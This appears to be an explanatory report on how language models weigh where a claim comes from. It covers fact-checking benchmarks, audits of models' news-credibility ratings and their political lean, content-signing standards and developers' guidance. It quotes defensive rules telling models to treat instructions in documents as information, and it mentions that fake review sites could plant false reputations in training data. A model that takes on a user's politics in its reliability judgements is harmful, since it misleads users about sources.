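Niwa and colleagues addressed this last problem in their Japanese benchmark, released in October 2026, by recording all the pages a model could choose from. They took 1,913 claims from chatbots' answers to questions about misleading posts on Japanese social media. Human annotators decided whether web pages supported each claim, refuted it or did neither, and marked the passage that settled the matter. The researchers then gave six models the evidence in three ways: the passage alone, a longer extract from the page that contained it, or short extracts from up to ten pages, including the right one. These are the F1 scores, with the three possible verdicts weighted equally:

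| Model | Passage alone | One page | Up to ten pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.770 | 0.701 | 0.700 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.753 | 0.718 | 0.705 |
| LLM-jp-4 | 0.752 | 0.670 | 0.624 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Ja | 0.724 | 0.629 | 0.581 |
| Qwen3-Swallow | 0.695 | 0.670 | 0.622 |
| Llama-3.1-Swallow | 0.691 | 0.569 | 0.458 |

The gap between the best and worst models grows from 0.08 with the passage alone to 0.25 with up to ten pages. GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 5 lose almost nothing when they have to choose among pages, while three of the four smaller open models lose about 0.05 and Llama-3.1-Swallow loses 0.11. Most of this difference would not appear in a test that supplied only the right passage.

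However, the tripling depends heavily on Llama-3.1-Swallow. Without it, the gap grows only from 0.075 to 0.124. When the researchers also told the models the date for which each claim should be judged, the gap across all six models grew from 0.11 to 0.19. Choosing a source separates the models, but how much depends on the prompt and on which models are included.

Niwa and colleagues also tested the models on claims shown with the original question and the chatbot's full answer. LLM-jp-4 still had the deciding passage, but it judged 93% of the claims supported, up from 54%. The instructions were to judge only the claim and to use the question and answer only to work out what the claim referred to. The other open models also did much worse, while GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 5 changed comparatively little. The open models seem to have treated the chatbot's answer as evidence for its own claims. A test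 that presents claims in isolation would miss this fault.

The benchmark tests whether a model can find the relevant page, but not whether it can discount an unreliable one. Every page came from a list of 1,397 approved domains, including those of government bodies, universities, newspapers and companies. The researchers left out two fact-checking sites so that models couldn't copy a finished verdict, which was a problem in the PolitiFact experiment by DeVerna and colleagues. To test whether models can discount bad sources, they could add unreliable pages to each set, some written as official reports and others as forum posts, along with pages about their publishers. Comparing results with one page and with ten, as the benchmark already does, would then help show whether a model had chosen the wrong source or misread the right one.

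## When is provenance a poor guide, and who decides what is reliable?

Provenance is a poor guide to claims that a model can check for itself and to sources that nobody has written about. People can also fake or buy a good origin. When a source does have a record, somebody still has to judge it, and rating companies, AI developers and the models themselves all do so. In one large audit, the models' judgments agreed more with each other than with those of human experts.

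### Claims a model can check directly

A claim's origin doesn't make it true or false. Someone who rejects a claim only because of where it came from commits what philosophers call the genetic fallacy. The opinion article on Canada's wildfires was right that the number of fires had fallen, even though its author reportedly had financial ties to oil companies.

Direct checking can sometimes replace trust almost completely. For example, a program can check a proof written in a formal language, accepting it only if each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps by fixed rules. A proof that passes is equally good whether an anonymous forum user or a professor wrote it.

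By Bayes' rule, the source of a claim hardly matters once the claim has passed a strong enough check. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a claim has a 10% chance of being true if it comes from a crank and a 90% chance if it comes from a professor. If true claims pass the check 999 times as often as false ones, passing it raises the chance to about 99.1% for the crank's claim and about 99.99% for the professor's. The gap shrinks from 80 percentage points to less than one.

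Even a machine-checked proof requires some trust. The program checks only the formal statement, so somebody must confirm that it means the same as the English sentence beside it, and that the author has not added an axiom to make the proof easier. The checking program must also be sound. But these are narrow questions, and none depends on the author's reputation.

A model can also check some claims in ordinary documents directly, by redoing a calculation, running code, or comparing a quotation with the original. Anyone who read the bixonimania papers to the end could have rejected them without finding out who wrote them. When a check takes little effort and is likely to be conclusive, a model should try it before investigating the publisher.

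Most claims about the world, however, eventually rest on something another person observed. A model can recalculate the average result of a clinical trial from the published data, but it usually can't tell whether the patients existed. It can't search the bed of Lake Constance for the *Maren Holt*. Judging whether a claim sounds plausible doesn't verify it either, because the model is only comparing the claim with what it learned from other documents, whose origins it seldom knows.

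*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a philosophy paper, describes two ways to decide whom to believe when experts disagree. One is to judge the issue, and the other is to judge the experts. The paper considers the first extremely unpromising for a novice, because the experts' training gives them a large advantage. A language model may know more statistics or medicine than a novice, so it can judge more issues for itself. In Pradhan and Goley's experiment, for example, models recognized impossible statistics when they reviewed them alone, but went wrong by giving weight to the analyst instead of using what they could check.

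### Newcomers, anonymous witnesses and poorly documented places

Judging by reputation favors sources that already have one. Others have written about a national newspaper for decades, while a new website, an anonymous witness or a small paper in a poorly documented region may have no such record. The disadvantage can perpetuate itself, because a source that models ignore gets fewer of the readers and citations it needs to build a record. When established institutions are all mistaken, the first person to point this out may be an outsider.

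Models know little about many news sources. In *LLMs left, right, and center* (2024), a GPT model was asked to label the political bias of news sites from their web addresses, and it could not classify about two-thirds of them. The paper adds that the model's ratings are less reliable for sources in non-English-speaking areas. *Profiling News Media for Factuality and Bias Using LLMs* (2025) describes a more thorough method, asking a model many questions based on fact-checkers' criteria and combining the answers. But the answers still come from the model's memory, so more questions can't supply facts it never learned about an outlet.

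The largest study of this problem is Yang and Menczer's *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings* (2023), revised in 2025 to cover nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta. They gave each model the web addresses of 7,523 news sites and asked it to rate each site's credibility from 0 to 1, or to answer −1 if it had no information about the site. All the models rated fewer of the less popular sites. Within each company's range, the larger models left more sites unrated, while the smaller ones made more mistakes. Five of the nine models mistook aldf.com, the American Lyme Disease Foundation's website, for that of the Animal Legal Defense Fund, whose address is aldf.org.

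When models did rate a site, their accuracy had no clear relation to the site's popularity, so the main problem with obscure sites was missing knowledge rather than inaccurate ratings. Models are right to decline to rate a site they don't know, as long as the rest of the system doesn't treat unknown sites as unreliable. The system that Alwasiak and colleagues built did this by giving a score of 0 to every site missing from its list.

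Much of the complaint about newcomers is about reputation, which is only one part of provenance. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, gives the example of someone who sits in a parked car with closed eyes and hears a stranger describe the passing traffic. The listener has some reason to believe the stranger, but loses it when they open their eyes and see that the stranger is blindfolded. The listener knows nothing about the stranger's reputation, and learns only that the stranger could not see the cars.

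A model can also ask where an anonymous witness's claim comes from. A resident's video of a flood outside her window has better provenance than a famous newspaper's rewrite of somebody else's report. The video may show a street, a shop sign or the weather, which the model can compare with maps and other records. If a newspaper has met the witness and vouches for her, the model can also consider the newspaper's record of handling such witnesses.

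This doesn't remove the unfairness. A model will still give too little credence to an accurate newcomer whose claim nobody can confirm, and if it gave newcomers more credence, it would give more to new hoax sites too. The model can reduce the harm by mentioning the claim and explaining how little evidence supports it, so that the user at least knows about it.

### Faked and purchased origins

Provenance, like genre, can mislead because people who want to deceive will imitate whatever readers trust. Pro-Russian sites used the name of *Le Point*, and John Mark Dougan invented local newspapers. Someone can also buy a respected newspaper, keep its name, archive and web address, and replace its editors. The paper's past record is still genuine, but it no longer describes the people doing the work. Yang and Menczer warn that people could create fake websites that review news sources, which would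 plant false reputations in models' training data.

The best defense is evidence that is hard to fake, such as years of coverage by unconnected reporters. A background check also needs dates, because a source may have earned its good record under a previous owner.

Signed content records can help with a narrower problem. The best-known standard is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. It works roughly like this:

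1. A camera or editing program writes a record of how it made or changed a file. The record may include the device, the time, the edits and any use of AI.
2. The program calculates a hash of the file, a short string that will almost certainly change if anyone alters the content.
3. It signs the record and the hash with a secret key.
4. A reader's software uses a matching public certificate to verify the signature, and recalculates the hash to see whether the file has changed.

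A valid signature shows that whoever controlled the key signed this record for this file, and that nobody has changed the protected content since. It does not show that the signer's statements are true. A photographer can take a signed picture of a staged scene, or put a false caption on a genuine one. Signatures made with a stolen key will look valid until the issuer cancels the certificate. A missing record proves very little, since most files never had one and many websites remove the record from uploaded pictures.

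If the bixonimania team had signed its papers, the signatures would have been valid even though the disease was invented. Marks that identify AI-written text have the same limit. Ball (2026), in *This Week in AI Docs*, reports that OpenAI has said in writing that its new text watermark cannot verify accuracy. Such tools can prevent some lies about where a file came from, but the reader must still judge whether the source is reliable.

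### Who rates the raters?

A model that relies on reliability ratings adopts the judgment of whoever made them. Ratings of news outlets are especially contentious, because a publisher can lose readers over a low score, and outlets differ in their politics as well as their accuracy. If the raters share a political bias, a model could spread it to millions of users as if it were source criticism.

Yang and Menczer compared the models' ratings with a list that other researchers had compiled from six sets of expert ratings, including NewsGuard's and Media Bias/Fact Check's. The six sets agreed closely, so the experts' ratings aren't arbitrary, though raters with similar standards could also overlook the same things. The measure was a rank correlation, in which 1 means two raters put the outlets in the same order and 0 means their orders are unrelated.

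On the 3,077 sites that every model rated, the average correlation was 0.79 between models and 0.50 between models and experts. Roughly, this means two models would put a random pair of outlets in the same order about four times in five, while a model and the experts would agree about two times in three. Guessing would produce agreement half the time. Individual models' correlations with the experts ranged only from 0.45 to 0.55, so choosing a different model would have made little difference.

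That agreement is much weaker than the figures in some other studies suggest, but the tasks differed. Loru and colleagues had models sort outlets into reliable and unreliable, and most of the disagreements were about outlets in the middle. All these models are from 2024 or early 2025. Newer models may know more about individual outlets, but Yang and Menczer found that neither larger size nor training in step-by-step reasoning consistently improved the ratings.

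To look for political bias, they used 2,683 outlets whose audiences' political leaning could be measured from sharing by registered Democrats and Republicans on Twitter. For each outlet, they subtracted the experts' rating from the model's. A model favored the left if this difference was higher on average for left-leaning outlets than for right-leaning ones. They then repeated the test after telling each model that it identified as a Democrat, an Independent or a Republican.

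When assigned no political role, seven of the nine models significantly favored left-leaning outlets (the paper's abstract says all nine). In the Democratic role, eight did. In the Republican role, all nine favored right-leaning outlets. In the Independent role, five models showed no significant bias and the other four had a milder preference for left-leaning outlets. This role also brought the ratings closer to the experts' than the default prompt did.

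These results show the direction of the bias more clearly than its size, because the comparison across models tests for statistical significance, and with thousands of outlets even a small difference can be significant. The method also treats the experts as neutral. If the experts were too hard on left-leaning outlets, a fair model would appear to favor the left. But the effect of the roles doesn't depend on who is right about the outlets, since one added sentence changed the ratings. A chatbot that adapts to its user's politics might therefore rate the same newspaper differently for different people.

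*News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans* (Neves, Jakob and Schmitt, 2026) compared three open models' credibility ratings of 47 American and German outlets with those of experts and the public. The models' ratings agreed strongly with the experts' and less strongly with the public's. For the American outlets, all three models' ratings were closest to those of people on the center-left, while the pattern for the German outlets was more mixed.

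Agreement with experts may be higher than in Yang and Menczer's audit because a sample of 47 outlets can consist mostly of well-known ones. The models' views may resemble center-left opinion because the models absorbed the politics of their training data, or because the American center-left's views of the media are closer to the experts'. Since the German results differ, a bias measured in one country is a poor basis for correcting a model everywhere.

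No choice of raters will satisfy everyone, but a developer can make the disagreement easier to examine by having the model present facts about an outlet's owner, funding and corrections. These facts are less disputed than a single score that combines them, and a user who sees them can reject the model's conclusion without rejecting the evidence. The model still selects which facts to mention, so its judgment is more visible but not neutral.

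### How a novice can choose between experts

Goldman considered a similar problem, in which a novice hears two supposed experts disagree and can't judge the subject directly. He lists five kinds of evidence the novice might use: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, assessments by third parties (including credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. A model with a search tool can obtain some evidence of each kind, but some kinds are much harder to obtain than others.

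A novice may be unable to judge an expert's premises but can notice whether the expert answers objections. If one side rebuts every point and the other never responds, this is some evidence that the first side knows more. A model can look for such exchanges, but web pages rarely contain direct replies to each other, so it may have to search for the other side's answer. Goldman warns that a quick, smooth response is a much weaker sign, because skilled debaters can appear better informed than they are. Language models have made such responses even easier to produce.

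**Agreement.** A model can easily count how many sources agree, but Goldman, like the historians, would not count copies as separate witnesses. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Even if the guru is usually right, the followers' agreement adds nothing. He shows this with Bayes' rule, which can be written as:

> odds after both = odds before × (chance that A makes the claim if it is true ÷ chance if it is false) × (chance that B then agrees if it is true ÷ chance if it is false)

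Suppose, with invented numbers, that a claim is equally likely to be true or false, and that source A makes it 80% of the time if it is true and 20% if it is false. The first ratio is 4, which raises the probability that the claim is true to 80%. If source B investigates independently and is equally accurate, the second ratio is also 4, and the probability rises to about 94%. But if B copies 40% of what A publishes without checking it, and its selection is unrelated to whether the claims are true, the second ratio is 40 ÷ 40, or 1, and the probability stays at 80%.

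B can read A's report and still add evidence if it looked for mistakes and would probably have found them. The model therefore needs to know how B reached its conclusion, which many pages don't explain. The same applies to asking a second model for confirmation. Yang and Menczer suggest that the nine models agreed so closely because they had learned from much of the same data, so nine matching ratings could provide little more evidence than one.

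A model can often look up a degree, a professional license or a publisher's rating, but a novice who relies on one of these has to trust whoever issued it. An official-sounding body may represent few people in its field, as the American College of Pediatricians does. Credentials and ratings are most useful when the assessor has demonstrated some skill of its own.

Ownership and funding are among the easier facts to find about a source if the source or an investigator has disclosed them. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies funded by nonprofits reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. The gap is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show that the companies' studies were wrong, since companies may choose to fund studies of drugs that already look promising. A bias shared by a whole field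 is harder to detect, because the people best able to notice it may share it.

Goldman thinks experts' track records may be a novice's best evidence. A novice can check some of an expert's past answers, because an answer that was hard to work out can become easy to verify later. Few people can calculate whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day can see whether one happens. Similarly, a car owner who couldn't diagnose a fault can tell whether the mechanic's repair worked.

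A model could use this method on a scale that no individual could manage, comparing thousands of a publisher's old claims about election results, company accounts or court rulings with what later happened. It would have to choose the claims at random for the comparison to be fair. A list of failed fact-checks is not a random sample, because fact-checkers look for suspicious claims from prominent sources. A large newspaper may therefore have more failures on record than a careless blog that nobody checks.

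The sample must also be fairly large. If one publisher is right 95% of the time and another 85%, then with 100 random claims from each, the margin of error on the 10-point gap is about 8 points. A small or new publisher may not have enough checkable claims. A good record on election results is also weak evidence that the same publisher's medical reporting is accurate.

Goldman concludes that novices can sometimes find good reasons to prefer one expert but often can't, and he offers no procedure that always works. A model that can't find such reasons should report the disagreement instead of choosing a side arbitrarily.

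### What developers ask of their models

Developers have begun to write down how their models should treat outside material. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its model Claude to behave, the company asks Claude to use good judgment about search results, documents and tool outputs. Claude may reasonably trust a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence that it is faulty, but should show "appropriate skepticism toward content from low-quality or unreliable websites". The passage doesn't explain how to do the difficult part, which is recognizing such websites.

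The constitution is more precise about instructions. If a web page or email contains instructions, Claude should treat them as information about the document, not as commands. Claude should also doubt unverified claims that a message comes from Anthropic, since people may imitate Anthropic to manipulate Claude. This is sound advice about source labels because it takes into account who could have written them.

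OpenAI made a similar rule in 2024. In the first version of its guidelines, quoted in Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, the company told models to assume that quoted text, attachments and tool outputs contain "untrusted data" and to treat any instructions in them as information. But obeying a document is a different fault from believing it, so a model could ignore every instruction it found online and still repeat a web page's claim that the *Maren Holt* sank in 1931.

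In October 2026, OpenAI reorganized the Model Spec around five values (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). One is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Another is to strengthen people's ability to understand and choose for themselves. These values support telling a user that an answer rests on a single unknown website, but by themselves they don't determine how much a model should believe that website.

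Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, notes that the spec now lists manipulation by third parties among its main risks, while the order of authority among instructions is essentially unchanged. He also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases. A useful example for source criticism would show a respected publisher and an unknown eyewitness disagreeing when the eyewitness has the better evidence.

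Written guidance also doesn't prove that a model follows it. *SpecEval* (2025) notes that it was unclear whether models follow their developers' published guidelines, and describes an automated audit that extracts statements from the guidelines, writes prompts to test each one and has models judge the answers. To audit how models treat unreliable websites this way, an auditor would first need an independent standard for which websites are unreliable. Otherwise, a model that misjudged a site could approve its own mistake when judging the answers.

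Google gives more concrete instructions to the people it hires to assess the quality of its search results. Its *Search Quality Rater Guidelines* ask them to research the reputation of a website and its authors, using reviews, news articles and expert opinions that the website did not produce. The guidelines suggest searching for the site's name while excluding the site's own pages. If reputable outside sources contradict what a website says about itself, raters should believe the outside sources.

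This is close to lateral reading. To protect small publishers, raters under the guidelines should not treat a lack of information about a small organization as a sign of a good or bad reputation. A developer could put these steps into a model's prompt or reward them in training. But Google wrote them for human raters, whose scores help it evaluate its search engine, so they are not evidence of how its Gemini models assess sources.
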